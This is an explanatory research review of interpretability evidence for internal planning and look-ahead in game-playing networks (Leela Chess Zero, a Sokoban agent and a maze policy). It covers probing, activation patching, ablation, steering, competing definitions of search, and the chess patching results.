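# Evidence of internal planning and look-ahead in game-playing neural networks

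## The networks and the tools for looking inside them

Programs that play board games have traditionally chosen their moves by search. They try a move, the opponent's replies and the answers to those replies, score the positions at the end of each line, and work back to the most promising move. Some neural networks now play chess and solve puzzle games well without a separate search program. They take in a position and, after a calculation of fixed length, return a preference among the available moves. That calculation may include something like looking ahead, with future moves represented inside the network, or it may be a very large stock of learned rules that link patterns in a position to a good move. Much of the evidence comes from three networks: the one inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and a policy that navigates mazes to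 reach a piece of cheese.

### Search programs and single forward passes

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) traces search-based chess engines from Deep Blue, which in 1997 became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match, to Stockfish, which most observers consider the strongest engine today. AlphaZero (2018) combined search with a neural network that had learned from games against itself. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source re-implementation of AlphaZero.

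Leela's network has a policy output, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Both guide a Monte Carlo tree search, a program that grows a tree of future positions one position at a time. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set out the rule it follows. Starting from the present position s, and again at every position further down the tree, the search takes the move a with the highest value of

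Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached after that move, P(s,a) is the policy's probability for the move, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has taken it, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a weight that grows slowly with the number of visits. The rule favors moves that have turned out well so far and moves with a high policy probability and few visits. When the search reaches a new position, it runs the network there once and uses the evaluation to update the average for each move that led there. At the end, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

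All of this is external search, in which a separate program calls the network on many future positions. When the engine is limited to evaluating a single position, it plays the policy network's top move, which the network computes in one forward pass (one run from input to output).

The Leela policy network plays strong chess without ever playing out a continuation. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) cite a bot on the chess site Lichess that used only a Leela policy network, slightly smaller than the one they studied, and reached ratings above 2600. They place that clearly below the best humans and far above most amateurs. Sandmann and colleagues ran the studied network itself on Lichess, with some randomness in the opening moves for variety, and got lower ratings of 2237 in rapid games and 2099 in blitz.

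A network's playing strength alone does not show how it chooses its moves. Human players and hand-designed engines look ahead to the moves they will make later. A network could instead learn that a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, is usually good, and recognize forks from the positions of the pieces alone. Enough such rules might produce very good play, and nobody knows in advance how many would be enough. Researchers therefore study the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

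### Leela's chess network

Both chess papers study Leela's network, which is a transformer, like most language models. A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Leela's network treats each of the 64 squares as a token and keeps 768 numbers per square. The starting numbers encode the piece on the square, general facts such as castling rights, and the other squares that some kind of piece could reach from there in one move. The network therefore does not have to learn this part of the geometry of chess.

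Fifteen successive layers then update the 64 lists. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. Each head computes a 64-by-64 grid of weights that determine how much each square takes in from every other. The 360 heads together compute about 1.5 million attention weights for each position. Jenner and colleagues count 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while Sandmann and colleagues give about 95 million for the same model. To score a move, the network combines only the final numbers of the square the piece leaves (the source) and the square where it lands (the target).

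That last feature makes the network easier to study. A move's score depends directly on two squares, and information about a move tends to be stored on the squares it involves, so it makes sense to examine what the network has stored on the square of a move that nobody has played yet. Monroe and colleagues, whose architecture paper describes the family this network belongs to, argue that earlier chess networks did not naturally allow this kind of square-by-square analysis.

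The original network takes the seven preceding positions as input along with the current one. Jenner and colleagues needed to alter positions slightly, and inventing a plausible history for each altered position would have been much harder. They therefore trained the network a little further, until it behaved the same with or without the history. The adjusted network was as strong as the original. Sandmann and colleagues mostly used the original network and downloaded each puzzle's source game to supply the real history.

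Leela's training matters for interpreting the results because its policy learned to imitate a search. In the training games, an earlier Leela network guided a tree search at every turn, and the search counted how often it visited each move. Training then pushed the new network's move probabilities toward those counts and its value estimate toward the actual result of the game. If a move scored well only after the search had explored a long sacrifice, it would still have a high count, and the network was trained to give it a high probability in one forward pass.

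The network may have learned the results of search without doing anything that resembles search, so a brilliant move from the policy is only weak evidence of look-ahead. However, the policy's training target contains only the move to play now, not the moves that follow. If the network represents later moves in the line, it does so either because they help it choose the first one or as a by-product.

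### The Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle on a grid of walls and floor squares, with some boxes and an equal number of target squares. The agent moves one square at a time. It pushes a box one square forward by moving into it, if the next square is free. It solves the level by getting every box onto a target.

In Sokoban, the agent can push boxes but cannot pull them, so some mistakes cannot be undone. If it pushes a box into a corner that isn't a target, the level becomes unsolvable, though this may not be apparent until dozens of steps later. An agent that goes for the nearest reward can make this kind of mistake with its first push, so researchers use the game to test planning.

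In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind built the agent to test whether a generic network would come to behave like a planner without any structure designed for planning. They called the architecture DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each time step to the next. In the convolutional version, the memory is a set of grids laid over the board, called channels, and the network updates each cell using the cells around it. The variant under study, DRC(3,3), has three such layers with 32 channels each and runs the whole stack three times before every action, which gives nine layers of computation in sequence. The last layer's output feeds back into the first. Because small convolutions carry information only a short way at a time, the network also summarizes each channel over the whole board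 and feeds the summary back to every square.

The agent, with 1.29 million parameters, is much smaller than Leela's network, but its memory lets it continue a calculation from one time step to the next, which Leela's network cannot do. Researchers can give the agent "thinking steps", in which they show it the same board repeatedly without carrying out its actions, and watch how its activations change.

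The agent was trained by model-free reinforcement learning, in which it acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its parameters so that rewarded behavior becomes more likely. It is not given rules in a form it could simulate or a search to imitate, so any plan inside it, meaning a represented sequence of future actions, cannot be a copy of a planner's output. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) trains a version that receives a reward of -0.1 for each step, +1 for putting a box on a target, -1 for taking it off again, and +10 for finishing the level. The levels are 10 by 10 squares with a border of wall and four boxes.

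Guez and colleagues found that DRC(3,3) solved 99% of test levels from the easiest of their three sets after a billion steps of training. A large network without recurrence solved 96%. I2A solved 84% when they ran it under their own conditions, even though it has a built-in mechanism for simulating the future.

Later work on the agent's internals uses separately trained copies. Taufeeque and colleagues' copy receives the board as a small color image. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained theirs for 250 million steps on an 8-by-8 symbolic description of the board. Results that both groups found therefore do not depend on the chance details of a single training run.

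### The maze policy

The maze network is a 15-layer convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters. Langosco and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes, and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later studied its internals in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner, so going to the cheese and going to the top right were rewarded alike. Placing the cheese elsewhere lets experimenters test the two behaviors separately, which makes the network useful for studying what it heads for, as distinct from how it works out a route.

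Mini and colleagues focused on a point about halfway through the network. The network has 128 channels there, each a 16-by-16 grid that maps onto the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. A person can view each grid as a picture to see where in the maze that channel is active.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations, without changing the network. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations by a set of weights for each possible answer, adds up the products, and picks the answer with the highest total. Bush and colleagues, for example, trained probes to predict whether the agent would later push a box off each Sokoban square, and in which direction. With five possible answers (up, down, left, right, never), a probe that reads the 32 channels at a single square needs only 160 weights.

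The classifier is deliberately kept small because the activations contain information about the present board, and a powerful classifier could use that to work out the likely future itself. Its success would then not be evidence that the network looks ahead.

Researchers use baselines to check whether a probe's accuracy depends on what the network has learned. Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a randomly initialized copy of Leela with the same architecture and inputs. Its activations still carry the board in scrambled form, so the probe's accuracy on this copy shows how well the probe and architecture can do without the network's training. The probe predicted where the player's second move would land (the third move of the line, counting the opponent's reply) with 92% accuracy on the trained network and 15% on the random one. The difference must come from training. Bush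 and colleagues instead trained baseline probes directly on the raw observation of the board, to test whether the answer is easy to get from the input without any network.

Accuracy can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. On most Sokoban boards, the agent never pushes a box off the majority of squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" would look accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore report macro F1, which scores each answer on its false alarms and misses, then averages those scores with equal weight.

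A good probe, with good baselines, shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not that the network uses it. A trained chess network might represent which squares are under threat, and the future move might be easy to infer from that even if nothing later in the network computes it. Taufeeque and colleagues make the general point in their 2024 paper that showing use requires changing the activations and seeing whether behavior changes to match.

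### Activation patching and the log-odds measure

Patching tests whether particular activations affect a network's output. The experimenter runs the network on a "clean" position and on a "corrupted" one that differs slightly, then repeats the clean run with a few activations replaced by those from the corrupted run. If the output changes a lot, the replaced activations held information that the network needed and that differed between the two positions.

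Patching is informative only if the corrupted position is chosen carefully. If it differs from the original in many ways, almost any patch will do damage, and the damage will mean little. Jenner and colleagues generated candidates by adding or removing a pawn or by moving one other piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the formerly best move to under 10% but barely affected a much weaker chess network. They reasoned that simple rules of thumb would mostly miss such a change, while a deeper calculation would catch it. This filter is sensible, but it shows only that the change is too subtle for one particular weak network.

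They measured the effect of a patch in log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct move. One of their patches reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average. A reduction of that size divides the odds by e^1.88, or about 6.6, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting point, so 50% falls to about 13%, 90% to about 58%, and 99% only to about 94%. A large reduction in log odds can therefore leave the network's choice of move unchanged if the network was confident enough to begin with.

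Patching shows that some activations matter for the difference between the two inputs, but by itself it does not show what they encode. A square's activations may matter because they store a future move or because an important piece stands on that square. Mini and colleagues tested what certain channels encode by replacing their activations with those from a different maze, once with the cheese in the same place and once with it somewhere else. If the channels encode little besides the cheese's position, the first swap should leave the policy's behavior largely unchanged and the second should redirect it.

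### Ablation

To ablate a component, researchers remove its contribution, usually by setting it to zero, and measure what the network can no longer do. The component can be as small as one of the 4,096 attention weights in a single head of Leela. Setting that weight to zero blocks the flow of information from one specific square to another and leaves the rest of the head working.

Zero may itself be an abnormal value for a component. If the component never outputs zero in normal play, forcing it to do so may disrupt the rest of the network, and the loss in performance then reflects both the missing information and the disruption. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, designed a less disruptive ablation for the Sokoban agent. They set a channel's previous value to zero and recomputed its activation from the previous observation only. The channel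 could no longer store a plan over time, but its values stayed closer to those that occurred in training. They also compared equal-sized groups of channels, since removing 59 channels will probably reduce performance more than removing 37, whatever the channels do.

If ablating a component lowers performance, the network needed that component in that setting. A small drop is harder to interpret because other components may do the same job. Even a large drop is only limited evidence that a capacity is located in that component.

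### Steering

Unlike ablation, which removes something from a network, steering adds to or edits its activations to push behavior in a chosen direction. The experimenter then checks whether the behavior changes as intended. For example, Mini and colleagues set just one activation out of 32,768 to a high value at a chosen spot on the grid and observed where the policy went.

A probe can also supply the direction of the push. Suppose h stands for the activations at a Sokoban square and p for a probe's weights for "a box will move up from here", so that the probe's score is the product h·p. Taufeeque and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, replaced h with

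h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

which is the smallest change that brings the score up to a chosen level α, and no change at all if the score is already there. They also set the scores for the other answers to zero. If the agent then pushes the box up, the probe has found something that can drive behavior, which its accuracy alone could not show.

Steering results depend on the strength of the edit, α. When α was too low, the edit did nothing, and when it was too high, the agent began to act at random. Experimenters usually search for a setting that works, as Mini and colleagues did by hand on one maze, which makes steering look somewhat more effective than it is. To control for this, Sandmann and colleagues put 50 random directions through the same procedure as their chosen ones, including the search for the best strength, so that any gain from merely disturbing the network would appear in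 both. Even then, successful steering shows only that the activations can control behavior. The network may ordinarily choose its moves in another way, and an edit at one square can contradict the activations for the rest of the board, creating a state that might never arise in normal play.

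## What would count as planning, look-ahead, search or heuristics

Probes can detect a future move in a network's activations, and interventions can show that the network's output depends on that representation. Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. Research groups define planning differently, so some of the apparent disagreement between their papers is about terminology.

### The definitions in use

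Guez and colleagues, who built the Sokoban agent, defined planning by behavior. They expected a planner to generalize easily to new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with extra time to compute. On generalization, they argued that there are so many possible boards that a network that simply maps each one to an answer will have difficulty being accurate on all of them, while a planner can work out what it needs by searching from the current board. That is plausible, but a large enough stock of rules might produce the same abilities without planning. Bush and colleagues raise this objection and look for evidence inside the agent instead.

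In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues complain that nobody had made precise what it means to say that the agent plans. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions and then ask when a network causally represents one. Let z_t stand for the network's activations at time t, s_k for a possible later state of the board, and a_k for the action the agent takes there. A simple model m, such as a linear probe, has to recover the later actions, so that on average

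a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) for k > t

and this has to stay true after an experimenter edits z_t. In other words, if the edit changes the plan that the probe reads, the agent's later actions must change to match.

This definition is less demanding than it may seem. The probe receives the later state s_k as an input, so the network need not have predicted it. Activations that amount to "if a box is on this square, push it left" can meet the definition even if nothing in the network works out where the boxes will be. The definition also doesn't restrict how the plan is produced, so an agent that had memorized the solution to a level and followed it would count as causally representing a plan.

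Taufeeque and colleagues therefore define search separately, as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. The plans may be partial, and the evaluation may rely on rules of thumb, but the network must have competing plans and choose between them.

Bush and colleagues' definition of planning falls between the two. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The memorizing agent fails this test because it evaluates nothing. An agent would pass if it formed one route for a box, detected that a wall blocked it and replaced it with another, even if it never held two routes at once. This helps explain why the two groups describe very similar agents differently. Bush and colleagues see a strong resemblance to search, while Taufeeque and colleagues concluded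 in 2024, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in their sense.

For chess, Jenner and colleagues claim only look-ahead, meaning that the network Leela represents future moves along one line of play and uses them to choose its current move. They did not test whether it compares lines. In a post of personal reflections on the paper, Jenner describes how a network could look ahead without comparing lines. It might examine a single promising line and, if that line turns out badly, fall back on a move that looks safe. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, and a later study, *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, reports evidence that it does.

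Language model researchers have drawn similar distinctions. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates representations that are merely compatible with planning, which a probe can detect, from sites where patching shows that the model uses them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds a condition for what it calls backward planning: the representation of a later word must also cause the model to write the words that lead up to it. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This counts as backward planning only if the representation also helps produce the "is" in between.

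The requirement that a represented future move affect the present choice matters more for Sokoban than for chess. Leela's network keeps no memory between positions and outputs only the present move, so any represented future move that affects its policy also affects the present choice. The Sokoban agent has a memory, so if an edit changes a push ten steps later, the agent may only be storing instructions for later, without using them to decide what to do now.

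### Planning without an explicit world model

Reinforcement learning researchers traditionally used a stricter definition, under which an agent plans if it uses an explicit world model to choose the actions with the best long-term consequences. A world model is a component that predicts what state follows from an action. MuZero, for example, learns a model of its game and runs Monte Carlo tree search on it. A model-free agent has no such component by definition, so this test would rule out the Sokoban agent regardless of what happens inside it. Leela's policy network also has no separate simulator once researchers detach it from the engine's search program.

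Bush and colleagues keep the rest of the definition but require only that the agent predict the consequences of its actions in some way. They point out that definitions in other fields have never required more. Classical AI defines planning as finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and the neuroscientists Mattar and Lengyel define it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes.

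The relaxed definition is harder to check. In a program like MuZero, an observer can list the positions that the search reached, read the evaluation of each and count the lines. In a network with no separate search component, the observer has to infer all of this. Bush and colleagues infer evaluation from changes in the network's plan. In some levels, the decoded plan initially sends a box along an obvious route that cannot work, then switches to a longer one. They call this suggestive, which seems right, because a local rule that erases any route ending at a wall could produce the same change without forecasting how the level will turn out. Counting that erasure as a crude evaluation would broaden "evaluate" to cover everything from a numerical forecast to a rule that cancels blocked paths.

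A strict definition makes a negative result hard to trust. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to find the value of each plan and did not succeed, but they accept that the agent may search using a different measure. *Searching for Searching for Search* is more pessimistic about the whole effort to detect search, because search can take many forms and no widely accepted definition covers them.

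### Three networks and one knight sacrifice

Jenner and colleagues' running example is a puzzle in which Black's king stands on h8 behind a pawn on h7. White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with the h7 pawn. This opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. Suppose three networks each give the knight move a probability of 90%.

The *pattern network* has learned the combination as a single pattern and never works out the position after the pawn captures. A commenter on Jenner's post described how this could happen. The network first learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. At first it plays the move too often. With more training it learns exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can drop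 back to h6 and block the check.

The *single-line network* starts from the knight move, computes the likely capture and the rook move that follows, and detects that the result is mate, which raises the probability of the knight move. If the line had failed, the network would have switched to a safe-looking move without computing what would follow.

The *comparing network* follows the knight sacrifice in the same way, but it also follows a queen check that wins a rook a few moves later. It evaluates the end of each line and picks the one that ends in mate.

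| Test | Pattern network | Single-line network | Comparing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the rook's move to h4 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Patch h4 with activations from a position where Black guards it | Knight move loses probability | Knight move loses probability | Knight move loses probability |
| Add a defense that never occurred in training | Still plays the knight move | Switches to a safe-looking move | Switches to the better of its other lines |
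| Read the winning estimate, after training that output without this kind of mate | Does not register the mate | Rises | Rises |

### Why probing and patching do not separate them

A probe succeeds on the pattern network because the pattern involves h4. To tell a sound sacrifice from an unsound one, the network has to represent whether the rook can reach that square and whether Black guards it. In positions where the sacrifice works, this information largely determines the third move, and a small probe may need nothing more. Comparison with a randomly initialized network does not distinguish the pattern network from one that looks ahead, since the pattern network also learned its conditions through training.

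A failed probe would also be weak evidence against look-ahead. Jenner recalls that the project's first idea was to probe for whole future boards, and that the result depended on how the experimenter encoded the board. A linear probe can find one encoding and miss another that a person would consider equivalent. It is also unclear what the label should be when several futures are plausible.

Patching gives the same result for a similar reason. Adding a black knight on g2, where it guards h4, makes all three networks stop recommending the sacrifice. Copying only the h4 activations from that position into the original one lowers the probability of the knight move in every case. In the pattern network, one of the conditions for the sacrifice is no longer met, and in the other two, the line no longer ends in mate. The size of the drop doesn't show which kind of network produced it. The commenter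 made this point about ablating h4, and it is central to the dispute over Leela itself.

Tracing information through a network in finer detail can show how it finds a move without establishing that it looks ahead. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) follows individual features through a chess network and interprets the results as look-ahead. One of its cases is a mate in two that begins with a knight sacrifice on g6. In another, the opponent's queen and rook threaten mate on h7. One attention component brings to h7 the information that a knight can defend that square, and another carries this information back to the square where the knight should go. But a learned rule for guarding a threatened square with a nearby knight could use the same two transfers.

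It would be better evidence if the same components did this work for different pieces, on different squares and in unrelated combinations, because a separate rule for each combination would then be a less likely explanation. Jenner makes this argument for some of Leela's attention heads. Such reuse doesn't rule out every pattern network, because rules for many different combinations could share basic parts, such as a circuit that computes which squares a bishop can reach.

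### Unfamiliar positions and estimates of winning

Suppose the training games never included Black answering the rook's check by retreating the bishop to h6. The pattern network has no exception for this and still plays the sacrifice. The single-line network computes the position after the rook move, applies what it has learned about bishops and blocked checks in general, and finds that the king is not mated. The comparing network does the same, then considers its other line. This test separates recognition from look-ahead more directly than the other three, provided the look-ahead reaches Black's reply.

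Results from real networks would probably be less clear-cut. In the discussion below the post, Jenner pointed out that generalization comes in degrees. A network that had seen a bishop block a rook's mate on h4 might still get it wrong with the rook on h3. Or it might handle the whole h-file, any mate by a rook, or mates by other pieces too. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle of a continuous range from memorized squares to a general algorithm. The commenter replied that look-ahead means being able to calculate through a combination that nobody has ever seen, so breadth is not the issue. On either view, an experiment would measure how far the network generalizes, and someone would still have to decide how much generalization counts as look-ahead.

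Experimenters also cannot remove a tactic from Leela's training games without training another network. They can test Leela on unusual positions instead, but these are also harder for a network that does look ahead. Such a network uses what it learned in training to choose which moves to examine and to judge where they lead, so in a strange enough position it may never examine the knight move. Success on unusual positions is therefore stronger evidence for look-ahead than failure is against it.

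With ordinary training, a network's estimate of its winning chances would not show whether it had calculated a forced mate or recognized a pattern, because it would be confident of winning either way. The pattern network has seen this arrangement of pieces in many games, and the side making the sacrifice usually won, so training has raised its value estimate for such positions. The commenter proposed removing one kind of mate from the examples that train the network to predict forced mates, but leaving it in the examples that train it to choose moves. A network that looks ahead can still predict the mate by playing the right moves internally and recognizing the final position as mate, while one that relies on patterns would choose the right move without predicting the mate.

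Jenner was not convinced that the result would be so clear. If both outputs are small additions to one large shared network, the mate prediction may also be able to use whatever the shared part learns about the tactic from choosing moves. Jenner expected the prediction to generalize correctly if the tactic was narrow enough. Leela's policy and value outputs share most of their computation. The last row of the table therefore assumes a pattern network that learns its two outputs fairly independently. A low estimate alongside a correct move is somewhat more informative, but it could also mean that the policy receives the result of a calculation that never reaches the value output.

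### Telling one line from several

The evidence about h4 can't show whether a network compares lines, because h4 belongs to the line that both look-ahead networks follow. Testing for comparison requires examining the line that the network rejects. In the comparing network, a probe should find the moves that follow the queen check, and patching the square where the rook is captured should change the score the network gives the check. The single-line network doesn't represent those later moves, so the patch should have little effect.

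This test requires positions with at least two serious continuations. Jenner and colleagues instead chose puzzles that have one best line and that Leela solves, so that they would know which moves to look for. When Leela fails a puzzle, it might be representing any of many wrong continuations.

Even a positive result would not rule out the pattern network, since it could have one pattern for the sacrifice and another for the queen check, each with its own important squares. The probabilities of all moves also have to add up to one, so anything that makes the queen check more likely will make the knight move less likely, whether or not the network compared the two lines internally. To show search in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense, researchers would need to find a value attached to each line and show that changing a value changes which line the network selects.

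Some networks would be hard to classify even if we knew exactly what they computed. For example, a network might consider one line of play at a time, discarding each until it finds one that looks good enough. It would generate and evaluate several plans without selecting the one with the highest value. This is planning by Bush and colleagues' definition but not quite search by Taufeeque and colleagues', though many programmers would call it a search.

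### Goals without search, and search without goals

A goal representation is a set of activations that encode what a network is heading for, where editing them changes its behavior. A network that has one doesn't necessarily search for ways to reach the goal, and a network that searches doesn't necessarily store its goal anywhere.

A maze policy could store the position of the cheese and, at each junction, take the open corridor that points most nearly toward it. Editing the stored position would send the policy somewhere else, so that position fully qualifies as a goal representation. But the policy never considers a route and will walk into dead ends. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* makes a related criticism of earlier research on language models, most of which looked for evidence of a goal rather than for reasoning about how to reach it.

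The comparing network could instead rank its lines by material, king safety and learned recognition of mating positions, with all these preferences fixed in its weights. No activation would then represent "win the game", so there would be no such activation to edit to make the network play to lose. Jenner's post likewise says that Leela could search without representing the objective of winning anywhere. Jenner considers it quite unlikely that Leela has a search that someone could redirect to a different goal.

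This matters to researchers who hope to find a network's search process and read its goal from it, or even replace the goal while leaving the network's abilities intact. *Searching for Searching for Search* describes that hope, which depends on finding search and an explicit goal together. The definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which introduced the idea that a trained network might itself be an optimizer, also requires both. A network can converge on an outcome without doing the kind of optimization that people have in mind. *Searching for Search* gives the example of an image classifier, which reduces a huge variety of pictures to a single label, layer by layer.

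The Sokoban agent shows how a preference can shape a plan without being encoded in it. Training penalized every step, and the agent generally prefers shorter routes. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), who call the agent a learned optimizer, found that the activations for a route do not weaken as the route gets longer, although they would if they recorded the accumulated penalty. The network extends its candidate routes only a few squares at a time, so a short route usually connects a box to a target before a long one does.

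## Future moves represented inside a chess network

Leela's network scores a move from its source and target squares alone, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that it also stores information about later moves on the squares those moves involve. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, the rook gives mate on h4 on the third move. If the network uses the rook's move to choose the knight move, its activations on h4 should strongly affect that choice, even though the knight never goes there.

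### Choosing the puzzles

The team doesn't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Many positions contain no tactics, and general rules are enough to find a good move. To find positions where such rules would probably fail, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that Lichess generated automatically from human games. In each puzzle, the player to move has an advantage that only one move preserves. Lichess also supplies the principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides, and the team used only puzzles where it has at least three moves.

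They removed the easy puzzles using Little Demon 2, a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters, less than 1% as many as the network under study. They discarded a puzzle if Little Demon 2 gave more than 10% probability to any of the moves the player had to find, if Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%, or if Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply less than 50%. The reply had to be predictable because the third move often depends on it, and they needed one clear third move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, 2.5% of the original set.

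In a post about the project, Jenner recalls that the team first ran experiments on ordinary tactics puzzles and got noisy results with mostly small effects. Jenner thinks pattern matching was enough to solve many of those puzzles. The results became cleaner as soon as the team discarded the puzzles that the weak network could solve. The paper reports that they chose the cutoffs by looking at puzzles and did not tune them on experimental results. But they adopted this kind of filter after seeing weak effects without it, so the paper's effect sizes describe positions where the effects are unusually clear. Jenner also writes that the mechanisms they found are much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in ordinary positions.

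Leela solves every puzzle in the set, so the correct line is always the line Leela would play. The experiments therefore cannot distinguish a representation of the best third move from a representation of the third move Leela will make. They also give no information about puzzles that Leela gets wrong.

The filter also changed the mix of tactics. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, compared with 47% before filtering. This usually means that the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it, as in the knight puzzle. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the filter kept more sacrifices because they are harder for the weak network. The main results are averages over all the remaining puzzles, so they are mostly evidence about how Leela handles sacrifices. Nearly all the effects are weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on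 different squares.

### Choosing the altered positions

When the researchers patched in activations from another puzzle chosen at random, many parts of the network seemed important, so they couldn't single out any of them. Small changes made to the position by hand worked much better, as long as they changed the best move for a reason that was not obvious. The researchers then used the weak network to find such changes automatically.

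For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred altered positions and kept only those that made Leela reject the original best move while lowering the weak network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. A larger drop in the weak network's log odds often had an obvious cause, such as an enemy pawn attacking the square where the player's piece would land.

The program also discarded positions that Leela's value output rated clearly better for the player. In those positions, the original move often lost probability only because the change had created an even better move, such as capturing a queen. From the remaining positions, the program picked the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities the least.

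In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6. A piece or pawn there blocks the rook on h4 from checking Black's king on h8, so the rook's move no longer gives mate and the sacrifice fails. To detect this from the starting position, a network has to connect an obstacle on h6 with a rook that is still on d4 and the h-file, which Black's own pawn still blocks.

### The target square of the third move

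Each patch covered a single square after a single layer, and the team recorded how much it lowered the log odds of the correct move.

Two of the results were predictable from the design. In the early layers, the altered square has the largest effect because it is the only place where the two inputs differ. In the late layers, the target square of the first move has the largest effect because the network computes the move's score partly from the activations there.

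Patching the target square of the third move has an especially large effect in the middle layers. In layer 10, it lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. For comparison, the team excluded the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, found the largest effect among the remaining squares in each puzzle, and averaged these maximums over puzzles. The average was 0.55, which would reduce a probability of 50% only to about 37%. This is a demanding comparison because it uses the largest of about 60 effects in each puzzle.

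In the knight puzzle, the most important square is h6 in an early layer, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. The two inputs differ only on h6, so by the middle layers the network must have used the contents of h6 to change what it stores on h4. This is consistent with h4 holding some information about whether the rook's move works, but a network that had learned the combination as a pattern would need that information too.

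The effects on individual puzzles also varied a lot around the average. In *38.3* (Filan, 2024), a podcast interview, Jenner said that the effects were usually large where they appeared at all, and that a small intervention often cut the probability of the top move from 50% or 60% to around 10%. But some puzzles showed essentially no effect, even after filtering. The team looked at some of these by hand and could often find a reason, though Jenner accepted that this might not convince readers and called the inconsistency one of the big reasons for skepticism.

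Jenner's best guess is that the network always does some look-ahead, but that in some positions simpler heuristics already find the right move, so disrupting the look-ahead has no effect. This is plausible, since networks often have several ways of reaching the same answer. It is also hard to test, because any puzzle where the disruption has no effect is consistent with it.

### The missing reply

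The squares of the second move, the opponent's reply, do not show a comparable effect. They should if Leela calculates the line, because Black's pawn has to leave h7 before the rook can give mate along the h-file.

In most of the puzzles, the effect of the second move's target square is hard to isolate because the first move has the same target. In the other 17%, the second move's target is one of the comparison squares, none of which has an effect close to that of the first move's target. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* also found no significant direct effect from the square of the reply when it differs from the others, although its probes could read some information about the reply.

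Jenner and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that the reply is obvious in these puzzles, since they kept only those where even the weak network predicts it. The other is that removing the opponent's best reply from the calculation leaves only weaker replies, so the first move should look at least as good as before. The experiment measures how much worse the correct move looks, so it would miss any improvement.

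The second explanation works better for some tactics than for others. In the knight puzzle, Black's capture opens the file for the rook, so a calculation that no longer included the capture should fail to find the mate. The first explanation seems more likely to me in cases like that, but neither has been tested.

Patching the source squares had little effect. Leela seems to store most of its information about future moves on the squares where pieces will land, and Jenner and colleagues do not know why.

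### A head that links the third move to the first

Information on h4 can influence the knight move only if attention heads carry it to one of that move's squares, so the team patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn. One head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12, counting from zero), had a much larger average effect than any other.

In L12H12, the attention weight from the third move's target to the first move's target is often large, such as the weight from h4 to g6 in the knight puzzle. In 29.8% of puzzles, it is the largest of the head's 4,096 weights. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. This happens within a single forward pass.

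They then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The intervention changes only one of about 1.5 million attention weights, so general damage to the network is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

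However, the drop was smaller than 1.5 in most puzzles. L12H12 is very important in a minority of positions, and in the rest the information may travel by other routes or may not be needed. The head's place in the network fits the patching results, in which the third move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's target square dominates after layer 12.

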